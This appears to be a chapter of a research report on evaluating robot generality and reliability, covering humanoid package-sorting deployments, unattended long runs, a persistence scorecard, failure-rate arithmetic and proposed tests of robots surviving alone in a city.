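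The contest shows more about generality than Figure probably intended. Gérard normally works on visualizations and took part without training. Any healthy adult could probably have learned the job in minutes, while an earlier version of the robot needed dozens of hours of demonstrations to reach a slower speed.

The contest was part of a livestream in which the robots took turns sorting packages for days. techAU's *Figure's fleet of Humanoid Robots just sorted 80,000 packages in 64 hours* explains that the conveyor was a loop that tipped the packages back down the chute to the robots. The robots handled the same packages many times, so the 80,000 total measures endurance rather than variety. They sometimes misjudged a grip or dropped a bag.

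### Humanoids at work by late 2026

The largest humanoid deployment in parcel sorting is at a China Post center in Hangzhou, where 45 Robotera robots place small parcels on a sorting line. Global Times' *Largest embodied AI robot cluster enters mass parcel-feeding duty at postal hub* reported in November 2026 that each robot handled more than 1,500 parcels an hour. That is one every 2.4 seconds, a faster pace than Gérard's.

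The figure comes from Robotera, and other reports of the company's figures differ. *Китайская Robotera рассчитывает отправить тысячи гуманоидных роботов сортировать посылки в 2027 году* (2026) gives 500 to 600 parcels an hour at first and about 1,200 at best, with accuracy above 90 percent. It dates the start of the trial to April, while Global Times says September. If accuracy were only just above 90 percent, a robot sorting 1,500 parcels an hour could get nearly 150 wrong. The robots also set aside odd-shaped parcels, so people or other machines have to handle the hardest cases.

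This deployment is enough to move package sorting from "validated in lab" to "pilot deployment" on Rivière and Denain's scale. The field is so new that a project that began in April at the earliest can be called the longest-running large-scale deployment of humanoid robots (Henry-Fellows, 2026, *ChinaPost confirms longest running, large-scale humanoid robot deployment*).

In a smaller but longer-running deployment, Digit, a humanoid from Agility Robotics, carries plastic containers to conveyors at a Georgia warehouse run by the logistics company GXO. ekriti.gr's *Αυτό το ανθρωποειδές ρομπότ έχει ήδη μετακινήσει 100.000 κιβώτια* reports that it has moved more than 100,000 of them since the partnership began with trials in 2023. Over two years, that would be about 140 a day, very few for a warehouse. GXO plans to use Digit at two more sites from early 2027 (Peachey, 2026, *Humanoid robot deployment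 expands to two more GXO warehouses*).

GXO may install up to 1,000 of Apptronik's Apollo humanoids over four years, but only if trials succeed, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026). The Korea Times' *CJ Logistics deploys humanoid robots at warehouses in Korea* (2026) describes two humanoids in South Korea that put cushioning into boxes. CJ Logistics hopes to have one robot pick, sort, inspect and pack, which would be much better evidence of generality than any current deployment.

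Figure has tested its robots at BMW's plant in South Carolina, according to Fox News' *Humanoid robots work nonstop in package test*. The battery maker CATL uses humanoids to attach connectors, and Xiaomi has reported an eight-hour factory shift. But regular work is still unusual for humanoids. The research firm Counterpoint estimates that entertainment, research and data collection accounted for over 60 percent of the robots shipped between January and June 2026, according to Hindustan Times.

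A human shape helps little if a robot does only one job. Rivière and Denain found that it was rarely the best design for industrial work. Its main advantage is that the robot fits into buildings designed for people and could move between jobs there, but so far companies have mostly shown each robot doing one job.

### Many objects in one place

Vulcan's range of objects is a form of breadth. The robot may have to handle a book and then a soft toy that is new to both its software and its developers, which is the stricter kind of novelty that Chollet wanted.

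Almost everything else stays the same. The shelves have known dimensions, the goal never changes, and engineers can list in advance the ways the robot might fail and prepare a response to each. If none works, the robot can call a person.

Engineers can also change the building to remove the difficulty. The Los Angeles Times' *How an army of rolling robots acts as Santa's little helpers* (2026) describes a warehouse in Torrance, California, where 170 wheeled robots store and fetch boxes of Puma clothing and shoes on a purpose-built grid. The robots were available for work 99.7 percent of the time, but they move only boxes, not individual items. Nearly 100 people work there, and their jobs include loading clothes into the grid and packing individual orders by hand.

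Vulcan's stowing machine also depends heavily on its mechanical design. Hudson and colleagues say they preferred several specialized devices to fewer general ones, and they credit the machine's shape with making the problem tractable. People stow with two hands, using one to hold back the bands and shift the items. The robot has a hook for the bands, a plank for the items and belts for insertion, so it can match human speed even though it is worse than a person at handling items inside the compartment.

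General-purpose robot software does less well at this kind of work. *Drop-Then-Recovery* (2026) tested whether π0.5, the model that had tidied bedrooms in unfamiliar homes, could pick soft packages from a container. After training for the task, the model succeeded 63 percent of the time in one layout and 75 percent in another. Warehouse robots' reliability may therefore come largely from specialization, which would make it weaker evidence that similar robots could do other jobs.

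The best reply is that most robot demonstrations lack reliability. Many robotics papers report 10 to 50 attempts under conditions that the researchers chose. Amazon's researchers analyzed 100,000 attempts in a working warehouse and had people check every outcome. With that many attempts, their estimate of the damage rate, 0.24 percent, is precise to within about 0.03 percentage points, and rare problems appear, such as the pages of a book folding back against its neighbor. A robot that copes with a million products must be dealing with many situations that nobody planned for individually.

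This reply is convincing about objects but little else. Given Gao and colleagues' results, a robot's success with unfamiliar products is little reason to expect it to succeed in unfamiliar places or with unfamiliar instructions.

Warehouse operators could collect better evidence fairly easily by reporting the success rate for each product the first time a robot handles it, with refused items included in the total. They could also test the robot in a warehouse with different shelves, without further training. A harder test would be to give it the job of the person at the start of Amazon's stowing line, who looks for damaged packaging and expired dates and decides what to do about them.

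## Running for long periods without human help

Amazon's stowing robots can each put away well over a thousand items in an eight-hour shift, but people have to pick up what they drop and deal with what they can't handle. Working without that help is a separate milestone. Tan and Jaiswal thought researchers would want to see an extended run, which would be much less convincing if somebody had been helping the robot throughout.

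Unattended operation means running without interventions or resets. It differs from a long task, which ends, and then the robot stops and somebody tidies up. *Robots That Last* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a robot that carries out a 30-step kitchen instruction once with a robot that keeps the kitchen orderly for a month, while people move things, supplies run out and its own calibration drifts.

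A long video is weak evidence too, because someone may have cut it or sped it up, and helpers may have been off camera. A robot with nobody beside it may also be getting help remotely. Hindustan Times reports that some companies pay workers in low-wage countries to oversee small fleets of semi-autonomous delivery vehicles. Such a fleet could run for a year with nobody on site, even if every vehicle needed remote help several times a day.

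Whether supplying a robot with materials counts as human help is less clear. A napkin-folding robot, for example, needs somebody to bring napkins. A sensible rule would be to count help as an intervention only if a human worker in the same job wouldn't need it. Bringing the napkins would be acceptable, but straightening the stack so that the robot can grip the top one would be an intervention.

### What resets hide

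Rivière and Denain concluded that many demonstrations seem to depend on "heavy resets", and published results rarely count this work. The Toyota Research Institute's 1,800 trials on real robots, for example, needed about 1,800 resets. If each took two minutes, they would have taken 60 hours of human labor, which success rates don't measure.

*What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* points out that tests of language models don't have this burden. It also describes RoboArena, where volunteers compare pairs of robot control programs. Some teams that signed up as evaluators often left their assigned evaluations unfinished.

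Resetting the scene between attempts also removes problems that the robot caused itself. Suppose a robot puts plates away and leaves the cupboard door open one time in 20. If a person shuts the door before each attempt, the robot scores 95 percent. In a home where nobody shuts it, the robot has a 64 percent chance of leaving the door open at least once in 20 loads, and it may then bump into the door while carrying the next plate.

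He, Zhou and colleagues add that memory looks useless when every attempt starts afresh, because a robot can't benefit from having learned which drawer sticks at night, which shelf is usually empty on Fridays or how it cleaned up the last spill. Short tests also don't require a robot to plan around its battery, overheating or worn parts.

### The case for measuring persistence

Some researchers use the term *persistent autonomy* for a robot's ability to stay safely useful for a long time in a changing world while preserving or improving its ability to keep working. They want other researchers to treat any claim about long-running robots as incomplete without evidence of this ability. For example, "Our robot ran for 24 hours" leaves out how often people rescued the robot, why it stopped, which faults came back and whether the work was useful.

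They propose a scorecard with seven parts:

| Part | What to measure | The shortcut it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Useful work | Requested tasks completed, and unrequested work that people welcomed | Being busy without being useful |
| Human help | Number and length of interventions, and the average time between them | Relying on rescues |
| Availability | Share of scheduled time when the robot can work, with the causes of downtime | Ignoring hours spent charging or broken |
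| Recovery | Time from fault to resumed work, and the share of fixed faults that recur | Restarting without fixing the cause |
| Memory | Failures that come from out-of-date information | Remembering everything and correcting nothing |
| Resources | Energy, wear and maintenance for each unit of useful work | Wearing the robot out for a good score |
| Oversight | Whether the robot refuses tasks and asks for help at the right times | Looking safe by doing very little |

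They also give a formula for a single score. In words, the score is the robot's expected total over the whole period of:

*requested work + η × welcome unrequested work − λ₁ × human help − λ₂ × downtime − λ₃ × repeated failures − λ₄ × wear*

The robot must also be highly likely to stay in a safe and recoverable condition throughout. The Greek letters are weights chosen by the testers, and changing them can change the ranking. Suppose robot X completes 100 tasks a week with 60 minutes of human help, while robot Y completes 80 tasks with 5 minutes. If the testers subtract a tenth of a task for each minute of help, X scores higher, by 94 to 79.5. If they subtract half a task, Y scores higher, by 77.5 to 70. He, Zhou and colleagues therefore prefer the full scorecard, and accept a single score only if the testers fix the weights in advance and publish every part.

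One proposed test would leave a robot in a mock apartment or office for 72 hours. The robot starts with a map and basic skills, and new difficulties arrive every 12 hours. On the second day, somebody moves objects and blocks a route, and later a favor that was welcome the day before becomes a nuisance. On the third day, supplies run low and a sensor becomes noisy, and later several tasks overlap while the robot has a limited number of rescues left. The rules are public, but the exact events stay hidden until the test.

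### What speaks against it

The most obvious objection to long tests on real robots is their cost, which would favor wealthy laboratories. He, Zhou and colleagues agree that this is a serious concern. They suggest doing most of the work in ordinary simulations that can be reset, then moving to simulated homes that keep running from day to day, with only short trials on real robots.

Comparing robots fairly without resets seems to be a harder problem. Researchers reset the scene between trials partly so that every system faces the same conditions. Without resets, a robot that spills coffee in the first hour faces a harder test for the rest of the run than one that doesn't. Researchers could average results over many runs to reduce this difference, but *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?* describes even individual evaluations as extremely expensive. It favors tournaments that rank systems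 from a small number of comparisons, and a three-day run for each system would make those comparisons much slower.

He, Zhou and colleagues partly agree with the possible objection that reset tests are the right stepping stones for now, and say researchers should keep them. But they doubt that doing well on longer and longer reset tests leads to robots that people can leave alone. They predict that the two kinds of test will rank robots differently, and say their case would be weaker if rankings from reset tests reliably predicted which robots need little human help and rarely break down.

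There is a little evidence for replacing reset tests with long runs. In RobotAgentBench, the learned model InternVLA-A1.5 scored far below the coding agent Codex at manipulation but well above it at coping with changes during a task. However, those were separate simulated tests, not long runs. For now, the case for reporting human help is much stronger than the case for replacing reset tests, because reporting takes little effort and would make existing demonstrations easier to judge.

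### Mean time between failures

Engineers often describe reliability by the mean time between failures, or *M*. If a robot is equally likely to fail at any moment, its chance of failing in a very short interval is the length of the interval divided by *M*. Multiplying together the chances of surviving all the short intervals in a period of length *T* gives the chance of getting through the whole period without a failure:

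*exp(−T/M)*

A robot that fails once a month on average has only a 37 percent chance of a trouble-free month, because exp(−1) is about 0.37. For a household robot to have a 90 percent chance of running 30 days without failing, its mean time between failures, *M*, must satisfy exp(−30/*M*) = 0.9. *M* is then 30 divided by 0.105, or about 285 days (nine and a half months).

| Mean time between failures | Trouble-free day | Trouble-free week | Trouble-free month |
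|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 37% | 0.1% | Practically 0% |
| 1 week | 87% | 37% | 1.4% |
| 30 days | 97% | 79% | 37% |
| 285 days | 99.6% | 98% | 90% |

If the robot does ten chores a day, the allowed failure rate is about one in 2,850 chores. Figure's robots failed in 44 percent of attempts in unfamiliar homes in September 2026. The comparison is unfair if a failure can be as minor as an untidy bed. For unattended operation, a failure should probably mean anything that requires a person to step in.

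Repair time also matters. A robot that fails after every seven days of running is available more than 99.9 percent of the time if the householder can free it in five minutes, but only 70 percent of the time if it needs a technician who takes three days to come.

The 3/*n* rule for repeated trials has an equivalent here. After a run of length *T* without a failure, *M* could plausibly be as low as about *T*/3. To show that *M* is at least 285 days, testers would need about 850 days without a failure. A hundred robots running at once could accumulate that time in less than nine days, but such a short test would miss most problems caused by wear.

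The formula also assumes a constant failure rate, but new machines often have manufacturing defects and old ones wear out. Failures may cluster too, for instance when the family has guests and every room is in an unusual state.

### Earlier long runs

Researchers were leaving robots to run for weeks before robot foundation models existed. *Artificial Intelligence for Long-Term Robot Autonomy* (Kunze, Hawes and colleagues, 2018) surveyed robots that had worked for days, months or years outside controlled settings. Most of the indoor ones, such as museum guides, worked in separate sessions. Two projects tried to run robots continuously, with STRANDS reaching 28 days without interruption and Willow Garage reaching 13. By the rule above, 28 days would show only that *M* was at least about nine days.

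The survey covers navigation, perception, reasoning, planning, interaction and learning, but has no section on handling objects. A robot that travels around an office for a month without getting stuck has solved a real problem, but loading a dishwasher every evening is a different one.

Some of the longest runs involved regular human help. NASA's Opportunity rover passed its 5,000th day on Mars, but scientists on Earth refined its schedule every day. Wave gliders, which are simple, low-powered seagoing robots, have covered 7,400 kilometers in 221 days.

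Kunze and colleagues deliberately left out factories and warehouses. They say that if a robot has a complete model of its surroundings and nothing there changes, the problem reduces to keeping the machine working.

### DYNA's 24 hours of napkins

In a well-known 2025 example close to that simple case, Dyna Robotics had a pair of fixed robot arms take cloth napkins from a stack, fold each one four times and put it in a bin. *A Robot Learns How to Fold Napkins* (Pierce, 2025) reports that the arms folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours, at 60 percent of human speed and with a 99.4 percent success rate. The company's announcement (Dyna Robotics, 2025) gives the total as more than 800 and reports no human intervention.

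The robot finished 850 napkins, about one every 102 seconds, and got about five wrong. The more interesting result is that those errors didn't stop it. *Dyna Robotics unveils 'breakthrough in robust, real-world embodied AI'* (Allinson, 2025) reports that the company's earlier models usually lost stability after an hour or two and needed a person to correct them.

Dyna attributes the improvement to a reward model, a program that scores how well the task is going from moment to moment. The robot can use the scores to try different movements, notice mistakes such as picking up several napkins at once, and produce training data from its own work. The robot went from needing frequent help to running for eight hours, then 24 hours at low speed, and finally 24 hours at the published speed.

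Even if nobody helped, one 24-hour run shows only that the robot's mean time between interventions was at least about eight hours. The company also chose which run to publish and did not explain who refilled the stack or emptied the bin. The arms had no batteries to charge and stayed in one place, and the task never changed.

Dyna says the robot could also fold napkins at a customer's site where it had never trained, which is some evidence that its skills transfer to new places. Dyna's robots now work in hotels and laundries for up to 16 hours a day, according to heise online. A record of how often those customers had to step in would be much more useful than another 24-hour demonstration.

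### Xiaomi's home run and factory shift

Xiaomi, a Chinese maker of phones and cars, has tried running robots for longer in homes and a factory. In apartments for its staff, a robot using its Xiaomi-Robotics-1 model performed more than 50 consecutive actions across three rooms in over 30 minutes, according to *Гуманоидные роботы Xiaomi уже работают по 8 часов на заводе* (2026). This was a long task, but not a long period of unattended operation. Even if no one helped the robot, thirty minutes would show only that *M* was at least about ten minutes.

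The run is still impressive, because a robot must succeed at about 98.6 percent of its actions to have a 50 percent chance of completing 50 in a row. On four new and complicated jobs, such as refilling a printer, Xiaomi (2026) reported that the same model succeeded 75 percent of the time after fewer than 10 hours of demonstrations per job, and 85 percent after fewer than 40. The apartment actions were probably easier or more familiar, since the company had already collected over 7,200 hours of robot data in real homes. The robot may also have retried some of the apartment actions.

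Xiaomi announced on November 3, 2026 that its humanoid robots had taken on an eight-hour task at its car plant. Estado de Minas' *Xiaomi anuncia jornada de oito horas de robô humanoide em fábrica* (2026) reproduces the post. The robots sorted side panels for the console between the front seats. These panels are large, flexible and irregular, and they lie in containers in varying positions. The robots had to put them into racks in the order the cars would arrive on the line. Xiaomi said this met the workstation's demand for the day.

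Innovation Post's *Xiaomi ci riesce* describes a company video of two humanoids at work, which lasts just under six minutes and runs at up to 100 times normal speed. A counter in the video reaches 8 hours and 5 minutes of accumulated work. Robots recharged after 3 hours 2 minutes and again after 6 hours 3 minutes, but Xiaomi did not say how long the stops lasted, so the shift may have taken longer than eight hours. It is also unclear how the two robots divided the work. When one of them dropped a panel, a third robot on wheels picked it up.

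Xiaomi's earlier figures suggest how much help a shift might need. In March, its robots fitted nuts on both sides of a car part for three hours with a 90.2 percent success rate, while meeting a 76-second production cycle. At that pace, they would have attempted about 142 parts and failed on about 14, or one every 13 minutes. By July, their success rate was 98 percent, which would mean about one failure an hour. The success rate for panel sorting was 90 percent in July, and the company did not publish a new one for the eight-hour run.

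It also didn't publish the number of panels or say whether people stepped in. eWeek's *Xiaomi’s New Humanoid Robot Installs Nuts, Sorts Panels in EV Factory Trial* had argued that factory work could provide data on failure rates and human interventions. Xiaomi seems to collect some of this data, since TechNode's *Xiaomi says humanoid robots begin factory trials* (2026) reported that chief executive Lei Jun had listed mean time between failures among the company's key indicators in March.

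### Robots that take turns

Figure's livestreamed package test in May 2026 ran much longer. The company planned to run it for eight hours but kept going past 24, by which point it had counted more than 28,000 packages. According to Fox News, it helped that a stuck robot could reset itself automatically and that a faulty one could leave for maintenance while another took over. By 64 hours at least four robots had taken turns, according to techAU, and the engineers had decided to continue until something broke.

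An automatic reset is an advance if no person is involved, since recovery is part of the job. Swapping robots is also good engineering, but it means the workstation, not any single robot, ran for 64 hours.

A workstation with a spare robot can run much longer than either robot could without repair. Suppose each robot fails every eight hours on average, a spare takes over immediately, and a person repairs the broken robot in an hour. The workstation stops only if the second robot fails during that hour, which happens 12 percent of the time. On average, a viewer would see about 76 hours of continuous robot work, during which the person would have made seven or eight repairs.

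A test by the Chinese company AgiBot looked less successful but is probably more informative. In November 2026, six of its robots worked for 24 hours in a convenience store in Shanghai. NDTV's *Two Humanoid Robots Fail 24-Hour Convenience Store Shift Challenge* (2026) reports that they completed 1,730 tasks, including 683 greetings, 369 item retrievals and deliveries, and 147 coffees. Greetings made up 39 percent of the total, so the total overstates how much physical work the robots did.

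Four robots did adequately. The robot that inspected and restocked shelves could not keep up with sales. The cleaning robot came across a full trash can, left its route, went outside and did not come back. Trash cans fill up on busy days, but a robot would never encounter a full one in a test where somebody empties it between attempts.

### Batteries, wear and repair

The Xiaomi robots worked for about three hours between charges. A bigger battery adds weight that the robot has to carry, which offsets some of the gain. Wheels are more efficient than legs on a flat factory floor, and Estado de Minas notes that a wheeled base also leaves room for a larger battery. For a fixed job, the simplest solution is to plug the robot in, as can be done with a pair of arms on a table.

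Wear takes longer to appear, so a three-day test would not reveal it. Wires break after enough bending, and the robot maker Reflex wants its wires to survive at least 20 million bends, according to Hindustan Times. If a robot sorts 1,250 packages an hour for 20 hours a day, a wire that bends once per package reaches 20 million bends in 800 days, and one that bends twice per package reaches it in 400.

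Self-repair could include noticing a weakened grip, recalibrating an arm, changing a battery or replacing a broken finger. Figure's robots left the floor when something was wrong, which requires detecting the fault but leaves the repair to somebody else. Replacing parts is a precise assembly job, often in a tight space, so it combines many of the difficulties of flat-pack furniture and computer cables. Alex Gajewski, who co-founded the robotics laboratory Pantograph, told Hindustan Times that a robot able to assemble others like itself would arrive in less than two years. Such a robot could presumably also do many repairs.

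### Which parts are intelligence

He, Zhou and colleagues argue that several of the hardest parts of persistence are learning problems, such as deciding which memories to keep, adapting to new habits without losing old skills, and weighing current work against future repairs. This is their reply to the objection that persistence is a poor measure of AI because it is mostly systems engineering.

A human-teleoperator baseline covering the same period would help to separate engineering problems from failures of judgment. A teleoperator could not make the battery last longer or keep a wire from snapping, so those are engineering problems. But a teleoperator would know what to do about a full trash can and would charge the robot before the lunchtime rush instead of during it, so when the software fails at these, the weakness is in its judgment.

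Some failures involve both hardware and software. If a gripper slowly goes out of alignment, the cause is mechanical, but a person would soon notice the misses and aim a little to one side. Software that can't make this correction will look less reliable than its hardware. Better hardware can hide this weakness, because a gripper that stays aligned never needs the correction.

Endurance alone is poor evidence of general intelligence. A wave glider can stay at sea for months with very limited abilities, and He, Zhou and colleagues accept that a persistent robot may still be narrow. A long run is better evidence the more the robot's surroundings and tasks change, provided that nobody steps in to deal with the changes. A month of folding identical napkins would mainly test the robot's arms, whereas a month in the Shanghai store would also test whether it could cope with full bins, empty shelves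 and customers who wanted something new.

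## Surviving in an open city

The cleaning robot that left the Shanghai convenience store and didn't come back entered a much harder environment than the one it was built for. A store has staff and a place to charge, but on the street a robot would have to find power, shelter and repairs among people who have no particular reason to help it.

People sometimes suggest testing for general intelligence by having a robot get by alone in a city, but there is no agreed protocol for this. The closest proposals are a thought experiment about a distant planet and a joke about paying the rent.

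### The nearest proposals

*Embodied Cognitive Science*, a textbook chapter, describes a thought experiment that the Japanese psychologist Masanao Toda came up with in 1961. A robot called the Solitary Fungus Eater goes to another planet to collect uranium ore, and the more it collects, the more it earns. It runs on a fungus that grows there. Everything it does, including thinking, uses energy, and it dies if its fungus store runs out.

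Toda was dissatisfied with psychology experiments that studied one ability in isolation, such as having people memorize nonsense syllables. He thought researchers would learn more about intelligence from a complete system, even a simple one, that had to combine recognizing things, finding its way, handling objects and deciding what to do next. Hall made a similar argument for the coffee test.

The chapter uses the story to define self-sufficiency. A robot that collects soda cans in an office has to stop and recharge, and the cans pile up while it does. If it recharges for too long, it may never clear the backlog, which the chapter calls an *irrecoverable deficit*. A self-sufficient agent can avoid such deficits and maintain its own energy supply, so the definition excludes any robot that runs off a power cable.

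*Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) adds two needs that have little to do with energy. A self-driving vehicle with an out-of-date map can keep moving, but it will do badly in a changing city unless it notices the problem and sets itself the goal of updating the map. A delivery robot also needs others to accept its work as reliable. If faulty sensors make it leave packages in the wrong places, people and other machines may stop trusting it, even if its battery is full and its motors work.

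0dev's *The Struggle Bench* summarizes a benchmark that a Reddit user proposed as a joke. An AI model gets a server, an apartment and money for one month, and has to earn enough to pay its bills without committing cybercrime. Its score is the number of consecutive months in which it pays the rent and electricity. The rules are clearer than those of most serious proposals, but the AI has no body, so it could pass by doing freelance work online.

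### What a test would have to fix

A test should be long enough, relative to the robot's starting resources, that the robot can't pass by living off them. A robot that starts with $1,000, earns $700 a month and spends $900 would pass a three-month test but run out of money after five months. Testers could avoid this by giving the robot less money, running the test for longer or checking whether its finances and physical condition are getting worse.

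The rule from the last section also works for deciding what help to allow, with residents in place of workers. The robot may use any help that a human resident could also get. It could ask for directions, buy a train ticket or pay a repair shop the normal price, but its developers couldn't steer it or send a van. If its software runs in a distant data center, the robot should have to pay for that too.

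The table shows how much the choices matter.

| What to fix | An easy version | A demanding version |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | A week of good weather | A year, to include every season |
| Place | A district the developers have mapped | A city drawn at random after the developers freeze the software |
| Starting resources | Spare parts and a reserved charger | A charged battery and one month's costs |
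| Permitted help | Remote operators on call | Whatever any resident could ask for or buy |
| Failure | Permanent loss of the robot | A rescue by the developers, a day unable to move, an injury to somebody or a serious offense |

A company could pass the easy version with a modest delivery robot, and nobody is close to passing the demanding one.

Comparing robots would also be difficult. *Learning to Live* (2026), which followed one robot for one continuous day, points out that nobody can re-enact a day in the real world. Researchers can replay a recording of what the robot saw to a different version of the software, but the replay can't show how that version's actions would have changed what it saw later. If it had crossed the street earlier, for instance, it would have met different people. The best test would probably be to release several robots of each kind in the same city during the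 same weeks and compare their average results.

### What the city demands

**Traffic.** Junctions are among the hardest places for small robots. In *Confused by baby goats, having car nightmares*, Lichtenberg (2025) reports that MJ Burk Chun, co-founder of the sidewalk delivery robot company Serve Robotics, described how much time engineers spend on whether a robot is "safe enough to cross the street". They have to consider everything from the pedestrian signal to the state of the ground.

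The Chinese company Unitree has shown a humanoid walking in snow at −47°C for several hours, according to Rivière and Denain. The hardware can therefore stand the cold, but a robot on its own would also need to know when to stay indoors and have somewhere to go.

A robot's body limits which parts of a city it can use. *Towards Autonomous Micromobility through Scalable Urban Simulation* (2025) trained several kinds of robot in the same simulated streets. Four-legged robots went straight over difficult ground, wheeled robots took longer routes on even surfaces, and a humanoid learned to sidestep through narrow gaps. Many apartment buildings, shops and train stations would be inaccessible to a wheeled robot whenever the elevator was broken.

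**Charging.** The best four-legged robots last about two hours on a battery, and wheeled ones last 10 to 20. Four-legged robots handle stairs better, but they have to stay much closer to a charger. A robot with a two-hour battery can never safely be more than an hour from a charger that is working, unoccupied and available to it.

A Unitree G1 humanoid costs $13,500, and a thief could sell it or strip it for parts. The robot can't safely defend itself by force. It could call the police, but it is legally property, so its owner would be the victim.

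In Los Angeles, one of Serve's robots stopped because it couldn't interpret a pet baby goat in its path. No list of likely obstacles would have included a goat, but robots in a city regularly encounter things that are just as unexpected. Chun expects far more people to walk beside a delivery robot than to order from one, so the robot also has to avoid being a nuisance.

**Law.** "Robots don't have rights to be on sidewalks, people do," Chun said. A robot also can't rent a room, open a bank account or accept a fine in its own name, so a person or company has to do these things for it. For legal reasons alone, no robot can yet live in a city without human help, so a test would have to allow a legal owner who signs what the robot asks them to sign and gives no other help.

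### Pigeons, parking meters and cardboard robots

Pigeons live in most large cities, where they find food, avoid cars and cats, and raise their young. Few people would say they have general intelligence. Even organisms with no brain, such as jellyfish, can find food and evade predators, as the Queensland Brain Institute notes, although a brain improves an animal's odds by letting it remember where it found food and plan safer routes.

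Survival therefore can't be sufficient evidence of general intelligence. Developers can build whatever they know about cities into a robot, and by Chollet's argument, a built-in skill is little evidence of an ability to learn others. This weakens the objection that the comparison is unfair because pigeons inherit abilities that evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce, while a robot starts with nothing. Simple machines could look after themselves in a small way decades ago. An essay in the archive of Ars Electronica, an Austrian festival, mentions turtle-like robots, built after the Second World War from simple circuits, that found their way to lighted hutches to recharge.

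A robot could also survive by doing almost nothing. It could park in a sheltered corner, draw a little power from a solar panel and move only when somebody wanted the space. A solar-powered parking meter does roughly this. It stands in the street for years in all weather and takes in more money than it costs to run, so requiring a robot to cover its costs would not rule out this strategy.

The opposite problem is that a robot can survive because people look after it. For a project called Tweenbots, the designer Kacie Kinzer sent a small cardboard robot named Sam across Washington Square Park in New York. It had a motor, wheels and a flag with a request for passersby to point it toward its destination. According to the Museum of Modern Art, Kinzer expected someone to crush Sam or throw it away, but it always arrived. When it got stuck under a bench or against a curb, somebody freed it. One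 man ignored the flag and turned the robot around because it was heading for the road.

Russell reports in *Robots who need your help!* that the first crossing took 42 minutes and the help of 29 people. Russell wondered whether a less cute robot would have had the same reception.

Kinzer, in *Tweenbots*, calls them "human-dependent robots", and the project was about the people rather than the machine. The passersby supplied all of the intelligence in Sam's journey. But asking for help well is also a skill, and a human newcomer to a city depends on it. A robot with that skill would choose whom to ask, explain what it needs and judge the answer. Sam only displayed a request on its flag, and would have followed bad directions as readily as good ones.

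Giving the robot useful work is the simplest way to deal with all three cases. A stranger could set it one errand a day, such as returning a faulty umbrella, collecting a parcel from a shop it has never visited or finding out why the library is closed. Pigeons, parking meters and Sam would all fail the first errand. The errands would supply most of the evidence about intelligence, and survival would mainly show that the robot could do them without somebody maintaining it.

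A robot can do useful work without being able to survive on its own. Delivery robots carry food to customers every day, but their owners charge, repair and retrieve them.

### The embodied Turing test

Some researchers think matching an animal would be a major step toward general intelligence, though not sufficient. Zador, Escola and colleagues (2022) proposed the **embodied Turing test** in *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*. A robotic or simulated animal passes if its behavior is indistinguishable from that of the living one. Each species has its own version, so an artificial beaver might have to build a dam, and an artificial squirrel to jump through trees.

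They infer from Moravec's evolutionary account of why perception and movement are hard to build that most of the work of building general AI is matching those abilities in animals, and that the remaining step to human-level intelligence would be considerably smaller. Once a system matched one species, adapting it to others, and even to humans, "may be straightforward".

Researchers would proceed roughly in the order of evolution, from worms through flies, fish and rodents to primates. Worms already move toward food and away from threats. Other animals do this in more elaborate ways, such as by combining sight and smell, returning to remembered places and weighing a possible reward against a danger. Biologists have many recordings of these animals' behavior and models of their skeletons and muscles, so researchers could measure how closely a simulated mouse matches a real one. They could do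 most of the work in simulation before building a robot.

Unlike the city test, the scale gives credit for partial success. An artificial fish that can find food but can't escape a predator has a definite place on the roadmap, while in the city test a robot that fails on the first day gets the same result as one that fails in the eleventh month.

The argument's weakest part is the claim that the last step is small, because evolution's timetable is an uncertain guide to engineering. In 2022, Zador and colleagues thought language models had made substantial progress on Turing's conversational test, but that no AI system was close to passing the embodied one. Language models have since passed the conversational test without first matching a mouse's abilities. Zador and colleagues could reply that these models learned from text written by people with bodies, and so used the results of the earlier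 steps. If so, engineers can sometimes use those results without repeating the steps, and they don't always have to follow evolution's order.

The pass mark is also ambiguous, because the standard is skill "akin to" that of the living animal in one place and indistinguishable behavior in another. An artificial pigeon that didn't bob its head would fail the second standard even if it found food and avoided cars as well as a real one. The skill standard seems more useful for judging progress in robots.

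Zador and colleagues also stress efficiency, which matters to a robot whose computer and motors share a battery. A human brain uses about 20 watts. Training the language model GPT-3 took more than 1,000 megawatt-hours, enough to run a brain for about 5,700 years. The comparison is biased toward the brain because it omits the energy used in evolution, but a pigeon's brain runs on the energy from a small amount of food.

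### Delivery robots and walking tests

In February 2026, Rivière and Denain rated navigation as the most mature of the three areas they assessed. They point out that a robot can be 10 centimeters off when crossing a room but not when grasping a glass, and that navigation skills learned in simulation carry over to reality more reliably.

| Task | Verdict, February 2026 | What robots had done | Main limitation |
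|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver food at least 500 meters away | Pilot deployment | Paid deliveries by wheeled robots in Japan, four-legged robots in the UK and drones in the US | Small zones in a few cities |
| Carry a person through a large building | Pilot deployment | Wheelchairs took passengers between floors at Tokyo's Narita Airport | No single robot did the whole job; new buildings largely untested |
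| Inspect or search underwater, below 50 meters | Production deployment | Commercial surveys and pipe inspections | About two hours of battery life |

The sea is harder on machines than a sidewalk is, yet the underwater robots got the higher rating. A submersible inspecting a pipe meets few strangers, so a city seems to be difficult more because of its people than its terrain.

Rivière and Denain had no direct reliability figures for some of these systems and inferred that they were highly reliable because customers kept using them. That inference is reasonable for underwater robots, which are hard to rescue. It is weaker on land, where a company can keep a service going by sending staff whenever a robot gets stuck. Wheeled delivery robots occasionally get stuck, sometimes in the middle of the road.

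Serve's route-planning software suited Los Angeles, where traffic is heavy and fast, so its robots were very cautious at intersections. That caution did not fit Miami Beach, where drivers tend to cruise. A person who moved from one city to the other would adjust within days, probably without noticing. Chun's account suggests that the engineers had to work out what was different, so this is weak evidence that the robots themselves can transfer their skills to a new city.

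The company's figures are now much stronger. NewsBreak's *Serve Robotics Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) reports a delivery completion rate of 99.9 percent, robots that are 13 percent faster, and a launch in Gold Coast, Australia. At ten deliveries a day, a robot with that completion rate would have about a 74 percent chance of completing every delivery for 30 days. But staff can help with deliveries that count as completed, so the completion rate doesn't give the mean time between interventions.

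Serve also still needs investors' money to keep its robots on the street, although its revenue for the quarter rose to $2.8 million, about four times the figure a year earlier. Under the rules of the Struggle Bench, the robots would be spending their starting funds.

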